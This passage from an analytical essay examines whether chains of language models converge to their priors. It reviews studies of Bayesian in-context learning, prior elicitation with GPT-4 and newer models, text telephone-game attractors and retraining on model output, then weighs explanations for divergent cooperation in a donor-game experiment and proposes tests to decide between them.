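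The most successful participants were also the best to learn from, because sorting images efficiently, unlike free riding, does not leave anyone else worse off.

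## Language models as learners in a chain

A newcomer to the donor game learns only from the text of its prompt, which does not change the model's weights set in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. A chain of such learners should converge to their prior if the model combines the prompt with its prior by Bayes' rule and draws its answer at random from the resulting posterior. A model could meet one of these conditions but not the other.

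### Prediction as inference

The case for treating in-context learning as Bayesian starts with how language models are trained. Training text comes from many sources, and a model predicts the next word better if it infers the kind of source from the preceding words. The best possible prediction averages the predictions for each source, weighted by that source's posterior probability. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours something close to Bayesian inference, even though nobody programs it in.

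Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) tested this on small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They trained the networks from scratch, so they knew what a Bayesian learner would predict. In one task, each sequence lists balls drawn from a single urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. A Bayesian learner could use either of two priors. The memorising prior includes only the urns that appeared in training, so the learner uses the first few balls to work out which of those urns it is seeing. The generalising prior includes every possible mixture of balls, so the learner mostly follows the counts so far.

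Networks trained on many urns made predictions close to those of the learner that generalises, and those trained on few were closer to the learner that memorises. For numbers in between, the networks generalised at first and shifted to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks, and a Bayesian mixture of the two learners predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

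A network's prior therefore depends on how varied and how long its training was. A chain of memorising learners can never adopt anything outside their training set, because each learner gives it zero prior probability.

Already trained language models are harder to test, because nobody knows their prior in advance. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) studies how these models estimate a coin's bias from flips in the prompt. It concludes that they implicitly reason in a Bayesian way in simple cases, and that errors in more complex cases may come from poor priors rather than faulty updating. The theorem holds for any prior that the learners share, including a poor one.

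An ideal predictor would also be a sampler. Suppose a network predicts balls by averaging over urns, and a program draws a ball from these predictions, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The resulting sequence has the same probabilities as one made by picking a single urn at random from the posterior and drawing every ball from it. A language model at a temperature of 1 generates text this way, one word at a time. At 0.8, the setting in the donor game, a 70–30 choice between two words becomes about 74–26, which makes the model slightly more like a maximiser.

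However, developers further train chat models to give good answers, and a good answer to a prediction request is usually a single best estimate. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, it will give that answer almost every time, even at a temperature of 1. Researchers therefore have to test for each task whether chat models sample from a posterior.

### Reading GPT-4's priors

If the theorem applies to language models, experimenters can use chains to measure the models' priors. In 2022, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins used chains to probe BERT, an older language model. Zhu and Griffiths adapted the approach to prompts and applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024).

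In one task, GPT-4 predicts how long a random man will live, given his current age. If it predicts 80, a program picks a random age between 1 and 80 and puts it in the next prompt. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at a temperature of 1. They know exactly how the data are generated because a program does it, but they still have to assume that GPT-4 interprets the data correctly and answers by sampling from its posterior.

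Some of the tasks concerned everyday quantities such as lifespans. In others, GPT-4 estimated how often a coin lands heads, or how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. Zhu and Griffiths report how many steps the chains took to converge:

| Task | Steps to convergence |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 |
| Men's lifespans | 2 |
| Cake baking times | 3 |
| Film running times | 5 |
| Strength of a cause that produces an effect | 7 |
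| Strength of a cause that prevents an effect | 8 |
| Reigns of pharaohs | 8 |
| Length of poems | 10 |
| Film earnings | 11 |

The differences among the everyday quantities make sense for a Bayesian learner. Hearing that a man is 30 hardly changes a sensible estimate of his lifespan, so the starting value soon stops affecting the chain. The effect lasts longer for film earnings, because hearing that a film has already earned $300 million changes the estimate of its total a lot.

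For most tasks, GPT-4's distributions resembled those from human chains, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye. One exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

Zhu and Griffiths ran a stronger test on the causal tasks by checking how well the prior from the chains predicted GPT-4's judgments outside them, compared with a uniform prior, which assumes no preference. For causes that produce an effect, predictions from the chains' prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgments, against 0.85 for the uniform prior. For preventive causes, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the chains' prior had a slightly larger typical error. The chains' prior was therefore at best a little more useful than the uniform prior.

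The coin task gave the strangest result. The program gave GPT-4 the outcome of ten flips, asked it to predict the number of heads in another 100, and used this prediction as the coin's bias for the next ten flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. If this result reflected GPT-4's prior, then under that prior almost every coin would land on the same side every time.

Zhu and Griffiths consider this consistent with how people behave, citing Reali and Griffiths's naming chains, in which one name always took over. But when Reali and Griffiths used coins, nine of their ten chains of people moved toward an even split, the opposite of what GPT-4 did with coins.

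The reported convergence after one step is also doubtful, since Zhu and Griffiths say the distribution shifted gradually toward the extremes. For the causal tasks, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than in another. If they used it for coins too, it could easily have missed the change, because chains spreading out equally in both directions does not change the typical value.

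### A prior that isn't there

A learner that uses no prior about coins can produce the same pattern. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, consider a learner that repeats the observed frequency. After seeing seven heads in ten flips, it predicts 70 in 100. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed flips most probable.

Let *ωₜ* be the number of heads in the ten flips at step *t*. The learner's prediction becomes the bias of the next coin, so:

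*ωₜ₊₁* ~ Binomial(10, *ωₜ* / 10)

If ten flips give no heads, the learner predicts none, so the next coin can never land heads and the chain stays at 0. Likewise, the chain stays at 10 once all ten flips are heads. From any other value, it has some chance of reaching 0 or 10 on the next step, so every chain eventually gets stuck at one of them.

The starting value determines how often chains end at each extreme. Ten flips of a coin with bias *ωₜ* / 10 give *ωₜ* heads on average, so the expected number of heads never changes from its starting value, *ω₀*. Once every chain has reached 0 or 10, the average number of heads is 10 times the share of chains at 10. Therefore:

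P(chain ends at all heads) = *ω₀* / 10

Of the chains that start with three heads, 30% end at all heads and 70% at all tails. If the starting values are balanced around five, half the chains end at each extreme. Chance alone produces this pattern, much as genetic drift eliminates variants in a small population, but an experimenter would conclude that the learner has a strong prior for lopsided coins. Twelve steps produce most of the effect, since well over half of the chains that start near the middle would be stuck at an extreme by then.

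With repetition alone, chance would act too slowly to explain the human naming chains as well. Most of the objects that began with a 5:5 ratio would still have two names after four generations, whereas none of the students' objects had two.

Cui and Yu propose telling samplers from repeaters by varying the starting value and comparing where the chains end. A sampler's chains should end at the same distribution from any start, while a repeater's should not. They tried this on six models at a temperature of 1, with starting values between 0 and 10 heads.

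| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Around 50% heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Around 50% heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

For GPT-4o mini, the share of chains that ended at all heads matched the formula for a repeater. GPT-4o's chains nearly all reached 100% heads, but Cui and Yu don't think GPT-4o believes that coins always land heads. They found that it avoids predicting zero heads. Chains can therefore leave all tails but not all heads, so this quirk in how GPT-4o answers one unusual prompt eventually brings every chain to all heads.

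Cui and Yu also reran the lifespan task. A repeater would predict that a 40-year-old man will die at 40. The program would then pick an age below 40, and the chain would soon reach an age of 1. No model did this, and each model's chains ended at similar distributions wherever they started. A model can therefore behave like a repeater in one task but not in another.

If a chain's end point depends on its start, the chain has not converged to a prior. But the learner may not be a sampler even if the chain passes this check. Suppose a model always predicts 80 for a man of 80 or younger, and a few years more for an older one. Its chains would all end at 80, wherever they began, and the experimenter would conclude that the model expects every man to die at exactly 80. Cui and Yu acknowledge that some deterministic learners could pass, but they take this as a sign that such learners have a prior.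 That seems right, but the distribution at the end of the chain need not be that prior.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coin chains may have this problem. A prior worth 20 earlier flips, half of them heads, has a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points. If a learner with this prior always reports its average estimate instead of sampling, its chains settle around 50% heads with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The chains correctly show that the learner leans toward fair coins, but make it look about twice as certain as it is.

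### Newer models and a question about trust

Some experiments are now designed to vary where the chain starts. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used chains to study what 20 models expect in the Trust Game, where Player A sends some money to Player B, the experimenter triples it, and Player B decides how much to return. The models included members of the GPT-5 family, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

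Each prompt describes five earlier exchanges and asks what fraction the next Player B will return. The answer then sets the average return in the next five exchanges. Yan and colleagues started chains at nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, running 30 chains of 30 steps from each. All 20 models' chains converged, typically within 20 steps, whereas the chains of a model that just repeated the average it was shown would on average have stayed where they began.

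The final distributions differed between models. People return 37% on average in such experiments, and GPT-4.1's chains came closest to the human distribution. The chains of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast ended with lower predicted returns. Those of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around two separate values.

This is good evidence that models lean toward different answers, but the distributions may again be too narrow. Yan and colleagues describe the model's answer as its average estimate, but the theorem requires a sample from the posterior. Each prompt describes what happened to $75 in total, which is far more evidence than ten coin flips. If a model had the human prior, with a standard deviation of 0.114, and always reported its average estimate, its chains would have a standard deviation of only about 0.078.

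The prompt also asks the model to imagine being a researcher and predict what somebody else will do. This prediction may differ from what the model would do itself. Yan and colleagues tested this for GPT-4.1 by having it play Player B. The prior from the chains predicted its decisions with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for the human prior and 0.161 for a uniform one. The model's expectations about others therefore gave some information about its own choices, but hardly more than the human prior did.

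### Passing on whole texts

A coin's bias is a single number, and the experimenter knows how each number produces data. When models pass whole texts to one another, the hypotheses and the likelihood are unknown, and it is less clear what a prior would be defined over.

Such chains don't always settle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence, or translate it into another language and back. Some chains ended up repeating a small set of sentences, while others kept producing new ones until the experiment ended. Diversity could rise or fall, depending on the temperature and the first sentence. A chain that ends up repeating a small set of sentences resembles one with sinks, and if different first sentences lead to different sets, the first sentence continues to affect the output however long the chain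 runs.

Broad features of a text may converge even if its wording doesn't. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of texts. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. The chains began with 20 texts written by people, and each agent had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

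To measure where each feature was heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line relating its final value to its initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is 1 and *I* is 0, every text keeps its initial value. If *s* is 0, all texts end at the same value. The strength of the attractor is 1 − *s*. Its position is the value at which a text would stop changing, which is *I* / (1 − *s*). If texts that start at 0 end at 0.2 and texts that start at 1 end at 0.3, the attractor has a strength of 0.9 and lies at about 0.22.

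Freer instructions led to stronger attractors, which were strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other features and quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

A model's single answer often did not predict well how a chain would develop. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B, but after nine generations Llama's texts were much less toxic.

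Perez and colleagues also compared each of two models before and after it was trained to follow instructions. This training lowered the attractor for length, raised the one for difficulty, and strengthened attraction toward low toxicity. The attractors therefore reflect developers' choices as well as the models' initial training text.

Perez and colleagues avoid the word "prior" because they don't want to assume that language models have priors in the way people do. Their method makes no assumption about how the models learn. Applied to the two-norm example with a prior of 0.3, it would correctly put the attractor at 30% generous if the learners are samplers, but would put it at 50% if they are maximisers who see one donation. We can therefore infer a prior from an attractor's position only if we know that the learners are samplers. The straight line they fit can also have only one attractor.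 In some conditions, the positivity of the Llama texts split into two groups, and the estimated position could lie between them, where few texts end up.

Models also favour different languages than people do. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people, pairs of Llama 3 70B agents, and mixed pairs use an invented language to tell each other which picture they meant. Starting from random words, all three kinds of pairs developed languages that worked. The languages from pairs of agents had less variation than those from pairs of people and more often used one word for several pictures. Mixed pairs developed languages closer to the human ones. Part of the difference may come from the setup, in which Llama always chose the most probable output, removing one source of variation that people have.

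### What a short note loses

In many practical systems, agents pass on what they have learned in notes, and those notes are a bottleneck. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost this way with 56 small text-based games whose rules the agents had to discover. Six recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, played in chains of eight agents. Each agent played once, then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for its successor.

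The limit leaves enough room for the rules. When the weakest model received a note written by the games' designer, it reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts, compared with 0.6% without a note. But the chains learned only about as much in eight generations as a single agent with a full record of its own games learned in four attempts.

Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. Liu ran another version in which each agent still played from a 300-character note, but its writer could read the record of every earlier game. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Telling writers to include their evidence made little difference. A rule that takes several games to work out is easily lost when each writer sees only one game and the previous writer's conclusions.

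Liu connects this to iterated learning, in which a chain loses evidence and drifts toward what its learners already expect. But the agents in these chains also get new evidence by playing. This makes them closer to the learners in Perfors and Navarro's work, who see the world as well as their teacher's output. The agents' scores improve over the generations instead of returning to the level of an agent without a note. The experiment shows how much even capable models can lose through a narrow bottleneck, but it does not test whether the chains would end at a prior without the new evidence.

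### Retraining on a model's own output

Learning can also change a model's weights, for example when developers train it on text that earlier models wrote. Ren and colleagues (2024) treated this kind of repeated learning as a Bayesian chain. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises their result as showing that each generation amplifies the biases in the model's prior if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. Among samplers, repeated learning can make a bias easier to see, as in the naming chains of Reali and Griffiths, but cannot push it beyond the prior.

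Guo and colleagues retrained two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, which became the training data for the next. Every generation started again from the original model, so all the learners had the same initial biases, as the theorem requires. Guo and colleagues describe the parallel with iterated learning as structural rather than exact, since nobody has established when this kind of training approximates sampling from a posterior.

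They were mainly interested in compositional structure, in which sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. One set of chains kept every passage, one kept a random 70%, and one kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The scores measured how well a reader could answer questions about a passage or summarise it, and whether the passage contradicted itself. The random filter plays the same role as a neutral chain, because it discards as much text as the quality filter, but regardless of quality.

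| LLaMA-2 chains | Compositional structure at the start | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Random filter | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Quality filter | 0.41 | 0.48 |

In the unfiltered chains, structure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell. Guo and colleagues also started chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Structure in these chains began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, close to the result from natural text. Guo and colleagues consider this consistent with convergence to a prior. But the unfiltered chains that began with natural text had probably not finished changing, because their structure was still falling quickly, from 0.38 in the seventh generation to 0.31 in the tenth.

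Grammar also became more regular. In the unfiltered chains, the models increasingly replaced irregular English verb forms, such as "wrung", with regular ones, such as "wringed". On a scale where 1 means fully regular, the score for English rose from 0.62 to 0.87 with no filter, but only to 0.71 with the quality filter.

The random filter made almost no difference to compositional structure, so the quality filter helped because of which passages it kept. The models' own inclinations would have eroded that structure, but selecting for quality in every generation was enough to preserve it for as long as the experiment ran.

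## Whether convergence to priors explains the donor-game results

Vallinder and Hughes's populations may have diverged simply because new agents revised what they inherited toward the prior of the model they ran on. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem makes this explanation precise enough to test, although the experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways.

### Matching the experiment to the theorem

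| In the theorem | In the donor game |
|---|---|
| Learner | A newcomer, meaning the base model responding to a prompt that asks for a strategy |
| Hypothesis | The strategy the newcomer writes |
| Data | The survivors' strategies and final scores |
| Bottleneck | Six sentences and six numbers |
| Prior | The strategies the model leans toward for that prompt, whatever the advice |

In the theorem, learners infer a norm from what a teacher does, whereas newcomers in the donor game read the text of the norm itself. A Bayesian learner who trusted the text would have little left to infer and could copy it. Strategies change in the experiment because the prompt includes an instruction to modify the text. The transition probabilities therefore describe how a model rewrites text, which may have little to do with Bayes' rule.

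Repeated rewriting can converge even if the learners are not Bayesian. Guo and colleagues cite work in which non-Bayesian learners produced similar dynamics because they also learned imperfectly and reproduced what they had learned imperfectly. But the proof that the end point equals the prior depends on Bayes' rule. If learners don't follow that rule, the end point need not be the prior, so "attractor", the term Perez and colleagues prefer, describes it better.

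A written strategy also leaves some choices to the model during play. Gemini agents that plan a "moderate" donation must decide each time how much that is, so Gemini's biases can affect donations even when the strategies barely change.

Each newcomer has six teachers, which matters if it treats their strategies as evidence of a single norm. When learners in Smith's populations did this, one norm took over, and the starting point could determine which one. Convergence is also slower because survivors stay in the population. In the two-norm example with ten donations per newcomer, 61% of the initial distance to the prior remains after nine generations if newcomers replace everyone each time, and 78% if they replace a random half. With one donation per newcomer, only 2% remains even if half the population stays. Newcomers in the donor game read whole strategies, so their bottleneck may be closer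 to the ten-donation case.

Finally, payoffs determine who survives and also appear as scores in the newcomers' prompt. A newcomer can give more weight to advice with higher scores, so even a run with random survival would not be neutral if newcomers still saw the scores.

### Drift away from the first generation

If the first generation's strategies are draws from the prior, the theorem predicts no average change afterwards.

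Opening gifts are a good way to check this, since the donor has no information yet about the recipient's behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes print three strategies per model from each of the first and tenth generations. Gemini's give no numbers, but the others do:

| Model | Opening gifts, first generation | Opening gifts, tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40%, 40%, 40% | 55%, 60%, 62% |
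| GPT-4o | 20%, 20%, "a small percentage" | 1%, 6%, 6% |

The two models moved in opposite directions, and none of the later figures overlap with the earlier ones. However, these are examples from runs that Vallinder and Hughes don't identify. Agents in the same tenth-generation population have read much the same advice, so three similar strategies may provide little more evidence than one.

The individual runs are better evidence, at least for GPT-4o, because payoffs fell in all five. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in 32. It could be more likely than that, because the average can stay unchanged if a rare large rise balances many small falls. But GPT-4o populations also became less cooperative at the other two multipliers, which makes chance a poor explanation.

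Giving also fell in GPT-4o's best run, which Vallinder and Hughes chose for its high final payoff. This choice favours runs in which giving rose, so the fall is stronger evidence of a downward trend. The same choice exaggerates Claude's upward trend. Claude's payoff averaged over all five runs also rose, but a few successful runs can dominate that average.

So GPT-4o populations almost certainly drifted, and Claude populations probably did. Either the first generation did not start at the prior or some other assumption of the theorem failed.

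### Dependence on the start

As a chain converges to the prior, its state gradually stops depending on where it started. In Claude's five runs, however, the two populations that failed were the two with the least generous first generations.

Slow convergence to the prior would not explain why the gap between the Claude runs grew. Ten generations may be too few to converge with a wide bottleneck, in which case the starting point should still matter. But in a chain of samplers who each learn from one teacher, the expected gap between two starting points can only shrink. Initial giving in the Claude runs ranged only from 44% to 54%. Populations that kept to those levels would finish with about 238 and 554 units, whereas successful Claude populations earned thousands.

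Individual chains can move apart by chance, and five runs are too few to rule that out. The ten additional Claude runs that Vallinder and Hughes plot used the same settings, so they could settle this. If six of the 15 runs failed, for example, and those six had the least generous starts, the probability of that pattern arising by chance would be 1 in 5,005. Slow convergence could not then be the complete explanation, because something would have to be widening the initial differences.

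### The same direction at every multiplier

Claude populations became more cooperative and GPT-4o populations less cooperative whether gifts were multiplied by 1.5, 2 or 3. We would expect this if the trend came from the models and payoffs mattered little. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses players who adjust their choices in response to payoffs but also sometimes switch for other reasons (mutation). In this model, if players ignore payoffs, any bias in these switches determines how much they cooperate in the long run. A strong enough bias can also outweigh payoffs that favour the opposite choice.

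Selection could produce the same pattern, though. If generous players give only to partners who gave last time, refusing earns more than giving as long as the generous share of the population is below two thirds at a multiplier of 1.5, one half at 2, and one third at 3. A very stingy population would be below all three thresholds and a very generous one above them, so neither would change direction when the multiplier changed.

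The two explanations predict different results for populations in between. If selection matters, more Claude runs should succeed at a multiplier of 3 than at 1.5, and the successful runs should include some that started less generously. Vallinder and Hughes report only that the overall pattern stayed the same. The multiplier also appears in the prompt, so it could change the models' priors as well as their payoffs.

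### Newcomers who overshoot

In Claude's best run, newcomers often gave more than the previous generation's survivors, while in GPT-4o's they often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes offer this as tentative evidence of a transmission bias. It does support a bias, but one other than a pull back toward the first-generation strategies.

Selection in the best Claude run favoured generous agents in six generations, so the survivors were often more generous than average. If newcomers were drawn back toward the population's starting point, they should have given less than these survivors. In the best GPT-4o run, selection favoured generous agents in only two generations, so the same pull should usually have made newcomers give more than the survivors. If the reported differences are real, newcomers with both models moved further from the starting point.

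However, the comparison is across generations, so newcomers may look generous only because everyone gives more in the later generation. It would be better to compare newcomers with the survivors who play alongside them in the same generation. Vallinder and Hughes published heat maps of every agent's average donation, which contain the numbers needed for this.

The same heat maps could show how much selection contributed. Half the agents survive, so if newcomers on average matched the survivors, selection would raise giving by half the difference between survivors and dropouts. Selection alone could then explain Claude's increase of 4.35% per generation only if survivors gave about 8.7% more than dropouts on average, and GPT-4o's decline of 1.65% only if they gave about 3.3% less. Vallinder and Hughes plot this difference for each generation, but in the text they report only the number of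 generations in which it clearly favoured givers. Any change that selection doesn't explain would have to come from transmission or from agents responding to new partners.

### A different prompt, a different prior

The simplest way to keep convergence to priors as an explanation is to drop the assumption that the first generation starts at the relevant prior. A language model's prior depends on the prompt, and the instruction to create a strategy may bring out a different prior from the later instruction to modify advice. The chain would then drift from the first prior toward the second, and newcomers would go further in that direction than the survivors until the chain reached the second prior.

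The printed strategies suggest how this might happen. An instruction to modify advice encourages additions, and the two models added different things. All three tenth-generation Claude strategies include a bonus or another upward adjustment to gifts. All three tenth-generation GPT-4o strategies mention preserving or retaining resources, while only one of its three first-generation examples does. Small additions like these could accumulate over nine rounds of rewriting.

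This version fits the drift well, but it would fit drift in any direction, because we can no longer predict from the first generation where a population should end up. It can be tested only if someone separately measures the attractor of the later prompt, in runs where payoffs have no effect.

The bottleneck might also introduce a bias of its own. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), learners pass on estimates of three probabilities through a channel with limited capacity. When capacity is low, the channel consistently makes the estimates more even. In the donor game, the one-sentence limit might similarly favour strategies that are easy to state briefly. But every model had the same limit, so it alone cannot explain why Claude and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions.

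Amplification by maximisers might explain why the models ended up so far apart, since maximisers can turn a weak leaning into a strong one, but it doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's decline. A maximiser with no data picks its favourite hypothesis straight away. In the two-norm example with a prior of 0.3, a first generation of maximisers would therefore all be stingy. If later generations each saw two donations, the generous share would then rise to 10%. The chain moves away from the learners' favourite because it started there. GPT-4o's decline would require a first generation that sampled and later ones that maximised, although all of them ran at the same temperature.

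### Selection, scores and thresholds

Selection under different norms can explain both the opposite trends and the widening gap between Claude runs. Under Claude's sample tenth-generation rule, agents who refuse to donate end up with less, so stingy agents tend not to survive in a population that follows it. GPT-4o's rule rewards generosity too little to make up for what donors give away, so stingy agents tend to survive. Selection would then favour opposite behaviour in the two populations even if newcomers copied without bias.

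However, selection cannot explain why newcomers overshoot the survivors, because it only filters strategies that agents have already written. The direct evidence for selection is also weak.

The scores in the prompt could also make populations diverge. Survivors in a very stingy population finish with barely more than they started with, while those in a very generous one finish with thousands of units. A newcomer could infer from these scores whether generosity is working and adjust its strategy. Generous populations would then become more generous and stingy ones more cautious, even if a random half of each generation survived. This would explain the widening gap and could explain the overshooting. Vallinder and Hughes always showed newcomers the scores, so their runs cannot separate this effect from either selection or a fixed leaning.

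The cooperation threshold that Vallinder and Hughes suggest could arise from selection or from the scores, but it could also arise within a single generation. If a population opens by giving 20% and then follows GPT-4o's sample first-generation rule, its gifts soon fall to the minimum of 10%. If it opens at 60%, everyone qualifies for the rule's increase and gifts keep growing. A threshold therefore describes a population's behavior but doesn't identify its cause. It also leaves much of the difference between models unexplained, since Gemini populations began almost as generous as Claude's.

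### Did GPT-4o misunderstand the game?

GPT-4o may simply have played badly. One of its tenth-generation strategies opens with a gift of 1% "to maximize initial resource conservation". This could reflect confusion, since the total grows only through gifts. It could also reflect an accurate reading of the situation, since agents survive by finishing in the top half, and giving 1% is a good way to do that when other agents do little to penalise stinginess.

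*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that models in games with openly stated rewards may repeat strategies from their training data without working out a policy. If one model had read more about the donor game than another, its populations might do better for reasons unrelated to generosity. Having agents play against opponents with known rules would help test for this. An agent that understands the game should give little to opponents who ignore its past behaviour and more to opponents who reward giving.

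None of these explanations fits all the results on its own. Convergence to the first-generation strategies fits the fewest. A bias in how the models rewrite advice, reinforced by selection or by the scores, fits the most. It explains the opposite trends, the overshooting newcomers and the widening gap between Claude runs. But the evidence for this bias comes mainly from one run per model, and Vallinder and Hughes call the crucial comparison in those runs anecdotal.

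### What a neutral chain can change

The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues shows why a control without selection would help. The 20 agents in each run differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each problem. Agents never learned how the market paid them, that they could go bankrupt, or whether their answers were right. Unlike newcomers in the donor game, they could not reason about payoffs, so payoffs could affect the population only through selection.

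Besides the market that fined wrong answers, Pilgrim and colleagues ran one that instead charged agents for each token they produced, a token being a word or part of a word. They did ten runs of each market and ten of the neutral chain:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per problem, first round | Tokens per problem, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
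| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral chain | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, so charging for tokens also selected for wrong answers. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral chain's, which is good evidence that selection worked in opposite directions.

The neutral chain's rise in accuracy had a p-value of 0.039, which became 0.117 after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the 12 tests they ran. The measured rise is about half as large as the one in the market with fines, but it probably overstates how much rewriting alone would have raised accuracy in that market. The neutral chain replaced two agents per round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the market, so its prompts went through more rewriting.

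The neutral chain changed one of Pilgrim and colleagues' conclusions. Token use in the market with fines rose significantly between the first and last rounds, which would have looked like an effect of selection without the neutral chain. But token use also rose in the neutral chain, and the difference between the two in the final round could easily be chance. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute only three of the four changes in the markets to selection. The donor-game results allow only the comparison over time.

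The neutral chain also lost much of its variety. By the last round, descendants of only 6.7 of the 20 original prompts remained on average, even though the program removed agents at random. So if the tenth-generation strategies in a donor-game population all resemble one another, that alone doesn't show that selection favoured them.

The market is simpler than the donor game because its agents never interact, so a prompt's success doesn't depend on the other prompts. In the donor game, a strategy can be the best in one population and the worst in another. So although a neutral chain would isolate the effect of rewriting, experimenters would need further tests to identify how selection works.

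### An experiment that would decide

Experimenters would first need a pair of current models whose populations diverge. They cannot assume that the old ranking still holds. GPT-4o came last in the donor game, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models under a different selection rule.

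They should also separate writing strategies from applying them; the same model did both in the original experiment. If one additional model played every game, differences between populations could come only from the written strategies. Four tests would then distinguish between the explanations.

In a neutral chain, a program would choose the survivors at random and leave their scores out of the prompt. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, including the statement that the advice comes from the best performers, because that wording may affect how a model rewrites the advice. A second version would restore the real scores but keep random survival. Any trend that appeared only in this version would come from showing newcomers the scores.

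Each model would begin from the same sets of strategies, ranging from very stingy to very generous. Ten generations may be enough. Perez and colleagues found that attractors estimated from the first ten generations of their text chains predicted the texts after 50 generations reasonably well, though they checked this only by eye.

Gupta and colleagues come closest to running this test in a social dilemma. They gave agents on seven models either altruistic or selfish starting norms in a game about harvesting a shared resource, with ten trials per condition. When the resource grew back quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long populations survived, and the mix of starting norms for only 2%. When it grew back slowly, the choice of model accounted for 6% and the mix of starting norms for 2%, and another 11% came from starting norms affecting some models differently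 from others.

This suggests that the model can matter more than the starting norms. But the same agents played throughout, learned from their own results, and voted on group norms, so this game was not a transmission chain. Populations on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved alike when the resource grew back quickly, surviving for about 30 rounds whatever their starting norms. The large gap in the donor game may therefore depend on the game or the model version.

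One test would change the writer midway, with newcomers in each population coming from the other model after five generations. If the writer's leanings drive the trend, it should reverse. If the existing norms are self-sustaining, it should continue. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder guessed that one or two GPT-4o agents in a cooperative Claude population would lower the average slightly but would not thrive, because the others would withhold gifts from them. This prediction is about selection, and he had not tested it.

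Vallinder and Hughes suggested playing every new strategy, and the survivors' strategies that its writer read, against the same fixed set of opponents. The difference between the new strategies and the survivors' would then measure the bias directly.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Neutral chain without scores | Same starting strategies | Change of writer midway | Newcomers against fixed opponents |
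|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to first-generation strategies | No average change | Each model returns to its own first-generation level | Giving moves toward the new writer's first-generation level | Newcomers are closer than survivors to the first-generation level |
| A different prior for the later prompt | Each model drifts in its usual direction | Each model ends at its own level from any start | The drift turns toward the new writer's level | Newcomers overshoot survivors until the chain settles |
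| Amplification by maximisers | Drift that depends on temperature | Each model ends at an exaggerated version of its leaning | The drift turns toward the new writer's level | Newcomers share a bias and vary little |
| Selection under different norms | No average change | The start matters more than the writer | The old trend continues | Newcomers match survivors on average |
| Learning from scores | No average change, but trends return with the scores | The start matters, and so does how each model reads scores | The trend continues if both models read scores alike | Newcomers differ from survivors only after seeing scores |
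| A threshold caused by payoffs | No sudden split between runs | The outcome switches at a certain starting level | Giving holds up if it is already above the threshold | Newcomers match survivors on average |
| Misunderstanding the game | No firm prediction | Good norms decay as the model rewrites them | Norms decay under the confused writer | Gifts ignore whether opponents reward giving |

In the test with shared starting strategies, slow convergence would leave a gap between populations with different starts after ten generations, but the gap would shrink over time. If it widened, selection or the scores would have to be involved.

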